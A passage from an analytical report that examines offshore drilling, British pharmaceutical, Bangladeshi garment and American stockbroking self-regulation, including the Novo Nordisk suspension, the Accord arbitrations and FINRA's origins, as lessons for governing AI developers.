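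The industry opened the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. The API founded and housed it, against the commission's advice. The centre accredits the firms that audit companies' safety management systems, circulates lessons from incidents and publishes its members' combined safety data, without showing how each company performed. It does not send teams of experts from rival companies to grade rigs, and chief executives do not have to hear their companies' ratings in front of one another. In practice it is closer to Responsible Care after 2005 than to INPO. The government had meanwhile made safety management systems compulsory, so the audits now check whether companies are meeting a legal duty, and a company that fails one may have to answer to the regulator.

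No blowout in American waters has since spilled oil on the scale of the Deepwater Horizon. That is weak evidence that the centre works, because before 2010 the Gulf had gone three decades without a major spill from a blowout, and drillers had come to see that record as proof that they were safe.

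## British drug companies: a code that competitors enforce by complaint

British drug companies monitor one another by reading rivals' advertisements and complaining about them, whereas INPO's experts inspect one another's plants in confidence. A body funded by the industry rules on the complaints and publishes its reasons. Google had no such judge in the dispute over its Seoul commitments. The system handles disputed advertising claims well but is weaker at finding and punishing hidden misconduct, and companies now use it against one another only a few times a year.

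### The code and the regulator behind it

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the trade association for makers of prescription medicines, wrote the first version of its code in 1958. Since 1993 a partly independent division of the association, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), has handled complaints (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, 2015). Under the code, companies must be able to back up their claims about a medicine. They may not promote it before it has a licence, advertise prescription medicines to the public, or give doctors and pharmacists gifts to encourage its use. Clause 2, which the PMCPA reserves for serious cases, forbids conduct that discredits the industry.

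ABPI members must follow the code, and other companies can agree to. Some of its rules repeat laws that the government's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. If a company refuses to accept the PMCPA's authority, the PMCPA sends the complaint to the MHRA, so companies can't avoid scrutiny by staying out. The MHRA is less likely to step in against companies that accept the PMCPA's authority, because it routinely declines to investigate matters the PMCPA has already taken up.

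### How one company complains about another

A company must try to settle the matter directly before it can complain, under the rules in PMCPA's *Intercompany dialogue*. The full procedure has six steps:

1. **Talks.** The company tells its rival that it plans to complain and offers to discuss the problem at a senior level.
2. **Complaint.** If the rival refuses or the talks fail, the complaining company's chief executive or equivalent must sign or authorise a formal complaint. It cannot raise anything that the two companies have not discussed.
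3. **Reply.** A case manager at the PMCPA decides whether the complaint should go ahead. The accused company has 15 working days to respond.
4. **Ruling.** At least two members of the PMCPA's panel, not including the case manager, weigh the evidence from both sides. The complainant must show that a breach is more likely than not.
5. **Appeal.** Either side can go to the Appeal Board, whose chair is an independent lawyer. Independent members, such as doctors, pharmacists and a patients' representative, must outnumber the drug company executives in every case.
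6. **Undertaking and report.** A company in breach promises to stop at once and to take all possible steps to avoid a similar breach. The PMCPA publishes a report of the case, with each side's arguments and the reasons for the decision.

The company that loses pays a charge for each allegation. According to the PMCPA's annual report for 2025, a member company paid £5,000 for each allegation on which it accepted a ruling against it, and £13,000 for each on which it appealed and lost. A company that complains about a rival pays for the allegations that fail, but doctors and members of the public who complain pay nothing. Charging companies for failed allegations discourages the opportunistic accusations that Milgrom and his colleagues worried about. PMCPA's *Intercompany complaints* advises companies to cite as few clauses as possible, since a breach of one or two is enough to stop a rival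 from repeating a claim.

The PMCPA reports that the parties accepted, or the Appeal Board upheld, 98 per cent of its rulings on complaints received in 2024. Most rulings were never appealed, and the board overturned 19 of the 40 that were. Companies presumably appeal when they expect to win, so the panel's overall error rate is probably much lower than 19 in 40, but without an appeal stage those mistakes would have stood.

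The Appeal Board can add further sanctions to the undertaking and the charge:

- an audit of the company's procedures for following the code
- an order to recover material that the company has handed out
- a corrective statement
- a public reprimand
- a report to the ABPI's own board, which can suspend or expel the company

The PMCPA also advertises Clause 2 breaches in the medical press, partly at the company's expense. The heavier sanctions are rare. The 119 cases from 2024 led to 16 findings under Clause 2, two reprimands and two audits, and the Appeal Board reported no company to the ABPI's board.

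### Novo Nordisk's two-year suspension

In June 2021 someone who claimed to be a concerned health professional sent the PMCPA a screenshot of a LinkedIn post (PMCPA, *CASE AUTH/3525/6/21*). A training company was offering pharmacists and other professionals a free course on running a weight management service. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Saxenda, had agreed to pay for up to 13,000 people, under a contract worth up to £350,500. Anyone who finished the course could also get a free "patient group direction", which normally cost £79 and allowed them to supply Saxenda without a separate prescription for each patient.

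The complainant had neither the slides nor the contract. Novo supplied both when the PMCPA asked for its response, and they were more damaging than the post. Twenty-one slides covered Saxenda and the biology behind it, and only two mentioned rival drugs. One slide was titled "Pricing and Potential Profit". The contract entitled Novo's staff to attend the webinar and to receive participants' names so they could follow up.

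Novo replied that it had sponsored independent training at arm's length and on legal advice. It called the complaint malicious, linked it to two recent employment tribunal cases, and said it suspected that one of the people behind it was acting with another drug company. The PMCPA keeps complainants' names confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rival was involved.

The case then escalated:

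- **By June 2022** the panel had ruled that Novo had disguised its promotion and offered an inducement to prescribe, and that it had breached Clause 2.
- **In September 2022** the Appeal Board upheld every ruling that Novo contested. Novo admitted that the webinar would have failed the code's approval process if the company had made it itself. The board reprimanded Novo publicly and reported it to the ABPI.
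- **In October 2022** most members of the ABPI's board wanted to suspend Novo at once, but they fell short of the 75 per cent majority they needed. They ordered an audit instead.
- **In March 2023** the audit had not eased their concerns, and they voted unanimously to suspend Novo for two years.
- **In April 2024**, after a second audit, they doubted that Novo's global leadership had taken the case seriously enough.
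- **In March 2025**, after a third audit, they voted unanimously to restore its membership.

The suspension was only the eighth in 40 years, according to the ABPI. Novo lost its place on the association's committees and its access to briefings, but it remained bound by the code and could still sell all its medicines. The suspension was also embarrassing because Novo's British general manager, Pinder Sahota, had been the ABPI's president. *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI after code breach* (pharmaphorum, 2023) reported that he stepped down to distance himself from the case. A year after the complaint, Novo promised to stop the sponsorship, which was already due to have ended by then.

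Outsiders can't easily verify the improvement, because the audit details are confidential, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk accepted back into UK pharma group*. Novo is also among the twelve companies that breached Clause 2 in cases from 2024, when it was still suspended, though the conduct may have been older. Zetterqvist and colleagues describe four earlier Clause 2 rulings over Novo's promotion of Victoza, which has the same active ingredient as Saxenda. Novo had promoted the drug before it was licensed, partly through sponsored meetings disguised as scientific ones.

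The October vote exposed a weakness in the procedure, since a minority of a board made up of Novo's competitors could block a suspension that the majority wanted. In 2024 the PMCPA changed its rules so that the ABPI's board must accept the Appeal Board's recommendation to suspend or expel a company, unless the recommendation rests on an error or is manifestly disproportionate. The decision now lies mainly with the Appeal Board, where independent members outnumber those from the industry.

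### Nine years of complaints in Britain and Sweden

Zetterqvist and colleagues compared Britain's system with Sweden's, where the drug industry also runs its own code. They gathered every complaint from 2004 to 2012, and found that the two systems ruled against companies about equally often but learned of breaches in different ways:

| | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
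| Cases in breach | 597 | 536 |
| Complaints from drug companies | 243 (26%) | 255 (28%) |
| Complaints from health professionals | 370 (40%) | 68 (7%) |
| Complaints from the government's medicines regulator | 7 (1%) | 99 (11%) |
| Cases begun by the code body's own monitoring | 2 (0.2%) | 430 (47%) |
| Average charges per year, 2009–2012 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
| Charges as a share of drug sales | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

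Swedish companies must send their advertisements to an examiner, who checks them for breaches. The examiner's own checks uncovered 44 of the 101 cases that Sweden treated as serious. The PMCPA was also supposed to monitor advertising, but its monitoring produced two cases in nine years. A system that waits for complaints therefore probably misses many breaches, including serious ones.

British companies paid about €51 in charges for every €1 million of sales. The United States, where the government sues drug companies over illegal marketing, recovered about 0.8 per cent of sales through whistleblower lawsuits between 2009 and 2012, roughly 150 times the British share. Charges per case have stayed modest. Cases from 2024 that ended in a breach had an average of 3.5 allegations upheld, which would cost a member company about £17,500 at 2025 rates. Even if Novo had lost ten allegations on appeal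 at 2025 rates, it would have paid £130,000, little more than a third of what it was willing to spend on the course.

The industry replies that the charges are meant to cover the cost of handling complaints and, in the words of PMCPA's *Administrative charges*, "are not fines". The PMCPA has called publicity its main sanction. Companies dislike bad publicity, but it has not stopped them from reoffending. Seven companies, including Pfizer, Bayer and GlaxoSmithKline, each received more than ten serious rulings in the two countries. In 33 of the British cases, a company had broken an undertaking from an earlier case. Some of this reflects the size of the companies, which run many campaigns and so have more chances to break the rules, but the record is still poor for a system that relies on bad publicity.

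The PMCPA also has a financial interest in its rulings, because charges supplied £1.6 million of its £3.1 million income in 2025. There is little sign that this has made it harsher. The share of cases ending in a breach fell from 74 per cent for complaints received in 2022 to 58 per cent for those from 2024. The ABPI's members also pay a levy that rises or falls to cover the PMCPA's costs.

### Fewer complaints from rivals

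Competitors have largely stopped using the procedure that bears most resemblance to one rival policing another. They made about 27 complaints a year between 2004 and 2012. The PMCPA's figures for complaints that went ahead show how few there are now:

| Source of complaint | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Companies reporting themselves | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Health professionals | 68 | 83 | 61 |
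| Current or former employees and contractors | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| All sources | 130 | 119 | 100 |

The difference between complaints made and complaints that went ahead cannot explain the drop, since rivals made just ten complaints in 2025. The number has risen for two years but is still only a third of the old average.

One possible reason is that companies now settle more disputes in the compulsory talks, which would stop the offending advertisement but leave no published report for others to learn from. Companies may also have become more reluctant to complain, because they must pay for allegations that fail and the rival may retaliate with its own complaint. They may also have less to complain about, because they print fewer advertisements. In Sweden, the number in journals for health professionals fell from 1,962 in 2004 to 598 in 2012.

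Novo raised the possibility that rivals' employees complain as private individuals. Complaining this way is free, their names stay secret and no chief executive has to sign. Of the 61 health professionals whose complaints went ahead in 2025, the PMCPA had confirmed the profession of only 15. Nobody has shown how many of the others worked for competitors.

Mulinari later worked with the sociologist Piotr Ozieranski and others on the industry's rules for publishing its payments to patient groups and doctors. Supporters of self-regulation argue that companies have a strong incentive to watch and report competitors, so breaches will be rare and brief. *Disclosure of Pharmaceutical Industry Funding of Patient Organisations in Nordic Countries* (2022) tested this against companies' published payments and found no support for it. Some of the data were missing or incomplete, and companies reported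 them so differently that even a skilled researcher struggled to use them. Lexchin studied ten years of Canadian complaints in *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* (2023) and judged the country's two industry-run codes ineffective.

The ABPI takes a more favourable view. When Novo returned, the ABPI's chief executive, Richard Torbett, said Britain had some of the highest standards in the world and it was right that the company's "peers held them accountable" (ABPI, 2025). Novo's peers did suspend it, but the case officially began with a complaint from a health professional.

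### What rivals can and cannot see

Rivals are well placed to check a company's public claims. They know the clinical trials behind a claim, can read the advertisement as soon as doctors do, and lose sales if doctors believe it. From 2004 to 2012, 1,021 of the 1,950 British findings of breach concerned the accuracy or fairness of information, claims and comparisons, though many of those cases came from doctors.

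Competitors cannot hear what a sales representative tells a doctor in private or read a sponsorship contract. Zetterqvist and colleagues thought that breaches in private conversations might be the hardest to document and potentially the most serious. A complaint can still bring hidden evidence out, as in the Novo case, where a screenshot was enough to make the company produce its slides and its agreement. But the PMCPA is not an investigatory body and mostly relies on the accused company to answer fully. It could not have searched Novo's offices as the Goldstone Commission searched those of South African military intelligence.

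Employees can see things inside a company that its rivals cannot, but few of them now complain. American law gives whistleblowers a financial reason to come forward, while European law generally does not. Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari (2016), in *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation*, compared British rulings on the promotion of drugs for unlicensed uses with American cases that whistleblowers had started.

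Companies also have little reason to report a practice that they share. Novo argued on appeal that free patient group directions sponsored by drug companies were not uncommon. The complainant replied that Novo had given no examples. If Novo was right, its competitors had ignored the practice or were doing it themselves. AI developers could also leave problems unreported. They can test a rival's released model and dispute the rival's claims about it, but they cannot see how the rival trained it, and they are unlikely to complain about a safety test that they all skip.

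Slow rulings are another limit. The PMCPA took an average of 52 weeks to complete cases from 2024, about two months less than for cases from 2023 but still long enough for most advertising campaigns to finish. In 2025 it received 262 complaints, 70 of which did not concern drug companies. It issued 161 rulings that year, about 50% more than in 2024, and cut the number of open cases from 155 to 81.

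In August 2026 the PMCPA (2026) proposed changes that would address some of these weaknesses. It wants wider powers to call in companies' materials and activities for checking, as part of a plan to become a more proactive regulator. Companies can currently leave the system while a complaint is pending, which delays any action and can leave the PMCPA to cover the costs. The proposal would keep a departing company liable for every complaint received before it gave notice. The PMCPA did not propose larger charges. The changes need approval at a general meeting of the ABPI, and the PMCPA aims to introduce them in early 2027.

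## Bangladesh garment factories: a safety pact with binding arbitration

The clothing brands that signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh in May 2013 made a contract with trade unions, which could take any brand to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the award. Enforcement therefore didn't depend on rivals complaining about one another, which British drug companies have almost stopped doing. The unions brought two cases, and both brands settled. North American companies set up a competing programme with much weaker obligations, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, and its factories completed at least as large a share of their repairs as the Accord's did. The Accord therefore gives clearer evidence about who should be able to enforce a code than about how much difference enforcement makes.

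### Why the brands signed

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,129 workers. Large cracks had appeared the day before. A bank and the shops on the lower floors closed, but several thousand garment workers went in to work. They had no strong union to back them if they refused. Auditors had checked two of the factories against an industry code shortly before the collapse.

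The brands did not employ these workers and had no legal duty to protect them. A garment factory also often sews for several brands, so a brand that pays for fire doors protects its rivals' orders at no cost to them. In 2012 unions and campaign groups drafted a memorandum on fire and building safety that needed at least four companies to sign. Only two did, the American company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo. Gap helped write the text but would not sign it, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, one of the groups involved.

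*After Rana Plaza* (Reinecke and Donaghey 2015) draws on interviews with 29 people about what changed after the collapse. The Workers Rights Consortium, a campaign group, gathered evidence of which brands had bought from the building, so those brands could no longer deny it. The unions and campaigners set a deadline of 15 May and agreed to insist on a binding contract, whereas the companies had no common position. Two international union federations then divided the largest buyers between them. UNI Global Union, which represents shop workers, pressed H&M, the biggest buyer from Bangladesh, while IndustriALL, which represents factory workers, pressed Inditex, the owner of Zara. H&M, which knew that the Clean Clothes Campaign was preparing a large campaign against it, signed on 15 May, and Inditex followed.

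Once the largest buyers had signed, smaller brands had less reason to fear that paying for safety would put them at a disadvantage. Others signed only when they came under pressure themselves. The British chain Edinburgh Woollen Mill signed a few days before protesters were due outside its shops. By the time of the first arbitration, more than 200 companies had joined.

The campaign groups had supplied much of the knowledge behind the text, but they signed only as witnesses, without a vote. They had no members to answer to, while many brands regarded the unions as insiders with a stake in the companies' success. H&M and Inditex already had agreements with the union federations. Unions were much weaker in Bangladesh, where workers had registered only 222 factory unions in an industry of at least 4,000 factories. The negotiators left factory owners out of the contract so that the owners could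 not obstruct it.

### What the contract required

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) ran for five years. Each brand had to:

- disclose all its suppliers in the country
- require those suppliers to make the repairs that inspectors ordered, by fixed deadlines
- negotiate prices that let a factory afford the repairs, or help in another way, such as with a loan
- keep ordering at least as much as before from its main suppliers for two years, where this was commercially viable
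- warn a factory that refused to cooperate and, if that failed, stop buying from it
- help pay for the programme in proportion to its purchases, up to $500,000 a year

The buyers' promise to keep ordering made their threat to leave more effective, because a factory owner who expects them to move to a cheaper country next season anyway has little reason to install sprinklers.

A steering committee ran the programme, with three seats for the brands, three for the unions and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN labour agency. The committee hired a chief inspector who could not also work for a company, a union or a factory. It could not interfere with his inspections or the publication of his reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. He had two weeks to send each report to the factory, the workers' representatives and the brands, and at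 most six weeks to publish it with the repair plan. The public could look up the hazards in any inspected factory, but the contract kept secret which brands bought from which factory.

A signatory with a complaint against another took it first to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to arbitrators, whose decision was final. Courts in the losing party's home country could enforce the award, and the New York Convention, which most countries have signed, obliges its members to honour foreign awards. A Swedish or German brand that neglected a factory near Dhaka could thus have an award enforced against it at home, without involving a Bangladeshi court.

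### Two brands at The Hague

The unions charged two brands with failing to make their suppliers finish repairs on time and failing to make the repairs affordable. For each charge, the committee sent one brand representative and one union representative to investigate. The investigators agreed on some facts, including that one of the brands had no systematic way of managing repairs until early 2016. But the committee could not reach a majority on either charge. In the case against that brand, the committee's three brand representatives found that the charge had no merit, its three union representatives found that it did, and the ILO's chair declined to vote.

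The unions began arbitration against one brand on 8 July 2016 and the other on 11 October. They asked for a ruling that the brands had broken the contract, for repair money to go into an account held by a third party, and for hazard pay for the workers. Each side chose one arbitrator. They could not agree on a third, so the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague that administers such cases, appointed the American lawyer Donald Donovan to preside.

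The brands argued that the case should not go ahead because the contract allowed appeals against decisions made by majority vote, and a tie was not a decision. If the arbitrators had accepted this, the three brand representatives could have blocked any claim by voting together whenever the chair abstained.

The arbitrators rejected the argument on 4 September 2017 in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2*. According to the passages quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *A Model for Business and Human Rights through International Arbitration*, they pointed out that an appeal would have required a union representative to "cross the floor" and vote against the unions' own claim. The signatories could not have meant to let a party appeal after losing the vote but not after tying it.

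The brands had also complained that the arbitration clause had flaws that might make it unworkable, but they agreed to arbitrate this one dispute under United Nations rules. A brand more determined to resist might have spent years fighting over the clause.

The brands then wanted the whole case kept confidential, while the unions pointed to a trend towards openness in international arbitration. The arbitrators found a genuine public interest in a contract that protected more than two million workers, but the contract also kept the links between brands and factories confidential. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2017), the arbitrators compromised by allowing publication of basic facts and edited rulings, but not the brands' names.

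Because the two companies' names were kept secret, shoppers did not know whom to boycott, even though fear of boycotts had helped bring brands into the pact. Secrecy also left every innocent signatory under some suspicion. But the arbitrators never ruled on whether either brand had broken the contract, so naming them would have punished both on the basis of an accusation.

According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018), the arbitrators told the parties to hand over certain documents by 21 November 2017. Two days after that deadline, the parties to the first case asked to pause the proceedings, including the remaining work on documents, and they had settled by 15 December. The parties to the second case, which was due for a hearing in March, settled on 17 January 2018, eight days after the unions filed their reply, according to the unions' law firm, Covington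 (2018). The timing suggests that the brands wanted to avoid disclosing their files and arguing the case before the arbitrators, though the unions also had reasons to save time and money.

The terms of the first settlement are confidential. In the second, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million (IndustriALL, *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand*, 2018). Of that, $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories, or about $13,000 a factory. The other $300,000 went to a fund that supports the two federations' own work in supply chains, which gives critics some reason to question the claimants' motives.

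According to the union, every known supplier of the brand had at least one unrepaired high-risk hazard, such as missing fire doors, when the case began. A year later, before any money was paid, one factory had increased its completed repairs from about 50 per cent to more than 90 per cent, but many others were still near 50 per cent. The brands had met the terms of both settlements by June 2018, and the arbitrators closed the cases in July.

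Enforcement was slow and expensive. The two cases took 17 and 15 months to settle under a five-year contract. The unions paid deposits of €150,000 for the arbitrators and administration, and each brand paid €75,000. Covington represented the unions for free. A Bangladeshi garment union could hardly have brought these cases alone, so the right to bring a claim was valuable partly because two large federations held it.

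### Why the unions, and not rival brands, brought the cases

Brands that helped pay for their suppliers' repairs had reason to want free riders punished. But the unions brought the charges, and in the recorded vote all three brand representatives sided with the accused. They may have judged the evidence correctly. But any brand could be charged next, and a ruling on how much a buyer must contribute to repairs could have cost them all money. The arbitration clause was useful because it let the unions pursue a complaint even if every brand preferred to drop it.

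The unions were not fully independent of the brands either. They bargain with the same companies over pay elsewhere, and Reinecke and Donaghey found that they considered how hard they could push without damaging those relations. This may be one reason they brought only two arbitrations under a pact with more than 200 companies, although 17 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections remained in January 2018. They also accepted a settlement that kept the brand's name secret.

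Workers could not go to arbitration themselves, but they could complain to the inspectors about unsafe conditions or reprisals. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) describes two such cases. In one, managers at the Dress and Dismatic factory in Dhaka forced nine workers to resign after their union reported that the building was overloaded. The Accord ordered the factory to reinstate them with back pay if it wanted to keep supplying the brands, and the factory did so in December 2015.

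At BEO Apparel, which supplied the German discounter Lidl, managers sacked 48 workers who had attended a meeting the Accord had called. The owner refused to take them back. During a visit by negotiators in February 2015, attackers beat the union's general secretary and several employees with sticks and iron bars. The owner closed the factory two weeks later, and about 1,000 people lost their jobs. The threat of losing orders is strong against an owner who wants to stay in business, but when he prefers to close, his workers suffer most of the harm.

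### The Alliance repaired its factories too

Walmart, Gap and other companies that objected to the Accord's legal force launched the Alliance in July 2013. According to its founding documents, its main purpose was "to further their common business interests" by making factories safer. Walmart had already benefited from giving outsiders no rights in such documents. When a labour rights group sued it in California on behalf of suppliers' workers, the company said its code of conduct existed to protect its own reputation, which left the workers with no standing to sue.

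| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | More than 200 brands, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions | 29 brands |
| **Who governed it** | Brands and unions in equal numbers, with an ILO chair | Brand representatives and outside experts, with unions only advising |
| **What bound the brands** | Duties on repairs, finance and orders, plus fees | Fees of up to $1 million a year |
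| **Who could enforce those duties** | Any signatory, through arbitration | Nobody, since only the fees were binding |
| **Factories cut off by September 2016** | 41 | 97 |
| **Share of repairs finished** | 83% in January 2018, later 89% | 93% in December 2018 |

The Accord's later figure comes from the Clean Clothes Campaign, and the Alliance's comes from its own final report, as summarised in Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. By the end the Alliance had dropped 178 factories for lack of progress, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018). Removing a factory presumably also removes its unfinished repairs from the count, which raises the average. By September 2016 the Accord had dropped about one factory for every 35 inspected, compared with about one in seven for the Alliance. Alliance brands had no contractual duty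 to help pay for repairs before they walked away.

Even allowing for this, the figures do not show that arbitration got more fire doors installed. In both programmes, specialist engineers inspected the factories, the reports were public, and an owner who refused to act risked losing many buyers at once. These shared features could explain the repairs.

The figures also don't show that voluntary promises would have been enough, because the Alliance never operated without the Accord. The two agreed on common standards and accepted each other's inspections at shared factories, so some of the repairs in the Alliance's total were at factories that Accord brands were also pressing. Donaghey and Reinecke found that comparison with the Accord pushed the Alliance to "level up". Under criticism for excluding workers, the Alliance set up an advisory labour committee, and at the committee's request it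 added a rule against reprisals. Before Rana Plaza, when no binding pact existed, voluntary audits had left more than 100,000 hazards in place, which the Accord's inspectors later found.

The Alliance compensated workers faster when inspections led to a factory's closure. It paid them up to two months' wages from its own fund, often within days. The Accord entitled workers to four to six months' pay but expected their unions to negotiate it with the employer. Of eight factories that had shut for good, one had compensated its workers in full and three had paid two to three months' wages, while talks continued over the other four. Some unionists whose own organisations had signed the Accord preferred the Alliance's method. Donaghey and Reinecke saw value in the Accord's slower method because it taught local unions to bargain, which they would still need to do after the brands had gone.

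Workers reported improved conditions, according to the Garment Supply Chain Governance Project's *Interim Report* (2018), but their reports do not show how much of the improvement came from the two pacts rather than from greater public attention or government action after the disaster. The two programmes covered 2,256 of the more than 7,100 factories that produced for export, leaving out about 37 per cent of the export workforce (NYU Stern 2017). Outside building safety, *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) found that workers in the lower tiers of clothing supply chains still faced poor conditions and chronic violations of their rights.

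### From Bangladesh to Pakistan

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and its members planned to hire a local company to monitor their suppliers. The Accord's signatories had already agreed on a successor, which took effect in June 2018. According to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018), the successor agreement was to hand the work to a national regulator once a committee of brands, unions, factory owners, the ILO and the Bangladeshi government agreed unanimously that the regulator was ready.

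In June 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council, a local non-governmental body, took over the inspections (RMG stands for ready-made garments). Factory owners, whom the negotiators had excluded in 2013, sit on its board with the brands and unions. Their seats give them more reason to accept the inspectors, but also some influence over the people who inspect their buildings.

The brands' obligations to the unions continued in a separate contract, the International Accord. It took effect on 1 September 2021 with 77 brands, and 147 had signed by that December, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh campaigners and labour activists celebrate new accord*. The contract kept the brands' duty to stop buying from factories that refuse to operate safely. In December 2022 the signatories announced that they were extending it to Pakistan, after a decade of campaigning there.

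By September 2026, 300 brands from 26 countries had signed, the most for any version of the pact, according to the International Accord (2026). They buy from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan that employ over 3.4 million people. The risk of arbitration has evidently not kept brands away, perhaps partly because the two that faced it could settle without being publicly named.

The Pakistan programme was due to expire at the end of 2025. More than 100 brands have signed up again, and the extension applies retroactively from 1 January 2026 (FashionUnited, *Fashion brands reaffirm support for Pakistan Accord for factory safety*). It runs to the end of 2026 and then renews automatically until the end of 2029 (International Accord, *Brands and Trade Unions Extend Pakistan Accord for Continued Worker Safety Improvements*).

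## American stockbrokers: self-regulation under a government agency

An American stockbroking firm that leaves the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a clothing brand can let its International Accord contract run out and keep buying from the same factories. FINRA is a private, non-profit company that writes rules for about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 brokers, inspects them, and fines or expels those that break the rules. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have modelled their planned Standards Authority on it. FINRA can end a broker's career, which none of the bodies in the earlier cases could do to an executive. But its predecessor ignored a price-fixing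 scheme among its own leading members, and the courts have begun to limit what FINRA may do without the SEC.

### From a New Deal code to compulsory membership

In 1933 Congress let industries write codes of fair competition with the force of law, and investment bankers wrote one. The Supreme Court struck down the whole system in 1935, partly because Congress had given away its power to make law. Many bankers wanted to keep their code, and the SEC lacked the staff to inspect thousands of small dealers who traded shares outside the stock exchanges. The Maloney Act of 1938 let such dealers form associations to police their members under SEC supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under the Act in 1939. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the Act passed, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" in case the industry failed to police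 itself.

Firms could stay out of the NASD, but the Act allowed members to deal with non-members on the same terms as the public, so outsiders paid the retail price for shares that members sold one another at a discount. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983 for nearly every firm that deals with the public.

### How Nasdaq's dealers fixed prices

The NASD also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers made their money on the gap between the price they paid for a share and the higher price they sold it for. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the gap could be as small as 12.5 cents. William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, studied 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares and found that for 70 of them dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth. By keeping to quarters, dealers kept the gap at 25 cents or more,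 so a customer who bought and then sold 1,000 shares paid at least $250 rather than as little as $125.

Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May dealers in Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and Amgen began quoting odd eighths at almost the same time, and the gap between buying and selling prices on those shares fell by nearly half. Dealers' costs had not changed overnight, so an innocent explanation is hard to find.

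The earlier model shows why the arrangement lasted without a written agreement. Every dealer could see every rival's prices on a screen, so detection was almost certain, and the same firms traded with one another every day. Dealers who narrowed the gap received angry telephone calls. The rivals therefore enforced the rule very effectively, and it made them all richer.

The NASD should have stopped them. The SEC concluded in August 1996 that the association had known of signs of the practice since about 1990 but had not properly investigated. Instead, the NASD had pursued small firms that traded quickly against the big dealers. The big dealers had complained about these firms and had great influence in the NASD's committees. The Justice Department sued 24 dealers, who settled and agreed to record samples of their traders' calls. Investors won about $1 billion in a separate settlement. The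 NASD promised to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years, moved its regulators into a separate subsidiary and gave outsiders more seats on its boards.

Two professors had uncovered the scheme from price data, and two government agencies punished it. The NASD had the power to do both, but it lacked the will because the firms it needed to confront ran it.

In 2007 the NASD, which had by then sold Nasdaq, merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated the exchange's member firms to form FINRA. Large firms no longer had to answer to two sets of examiners, and each member received $35,000 from the expected savings. FINRA's board must have more governors from outside the industry than from inside it.

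### Who controls FINRA

The member firms fund FINRA through fees that depend mainly on their revenue, the number of brokers they employ and how much they trade. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, it may spend fines only on certain purposes, such as investor education, staff training and new systems that the law requires, and it publishes how it spent them. This restriction gives FINRA's staff less reason to pursue fines than the British drug code's authority has, which relies on charges for much of its income.

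The SEC has three kinds of control:

- **Rules.** FINRA must file any new rule with the SEC, which usually asks for public comment before approving it. The SEC can also delete or rewrite an existing rule.
- **Inspection.** SEC staff examine FINRA's work and can examine the same firms themselves.
- **Appeals.** Anyone whom FINRA punishes can ask the SEC to overturn the decision.

The courts supervise the SEC in turn. In 2021 a seller of annuities and life insurance asked the SEC to change three FINRA rules that require members to arbitrate disputes with customers, and the SEC refused. On 21 July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC had not given adequate reasons and must reconsider, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit remands SEC's denial of FINRA arbitration rule challenge* (2026). The firm could not have escaped the rules by resigning from FINRA, so it needed someone outside FINRA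 to review them.

### From an examination to the courts

A disciplinary case can pass through seven stages:

1. **Detection.** FINRA's examiners visit firms on a schedule that depends on risk, its computers scan trades for signs of manipulation, and customers complain. In 2024 it received 11,908 complaints directly from investors.
2. **Investigation.** FINRA's enforcement lawyers can demand documents and testimony from any member firm or broker. Someone who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry for that alone.
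3. **Settlement or complaint.** Most of the accused accept a penalty without admitting or denying the findings. If they don't, FINRA files a formal complaint.
4. **Hearing.** A panel of three decides the case. A hearing officer whom FINRA employs presides, usually alongside two people with experience in the industry.
5. **Internal appeal.** Either side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a committee with members from inside and outside the industry.
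6. **The SEC.** A firm or broker who loses there can appeal to the SEC, which examines the evidence afresh. It can cancel or reduce a penalty but not increase it.
7. **The courts.** A federal appeals court can review the SEC's decision.

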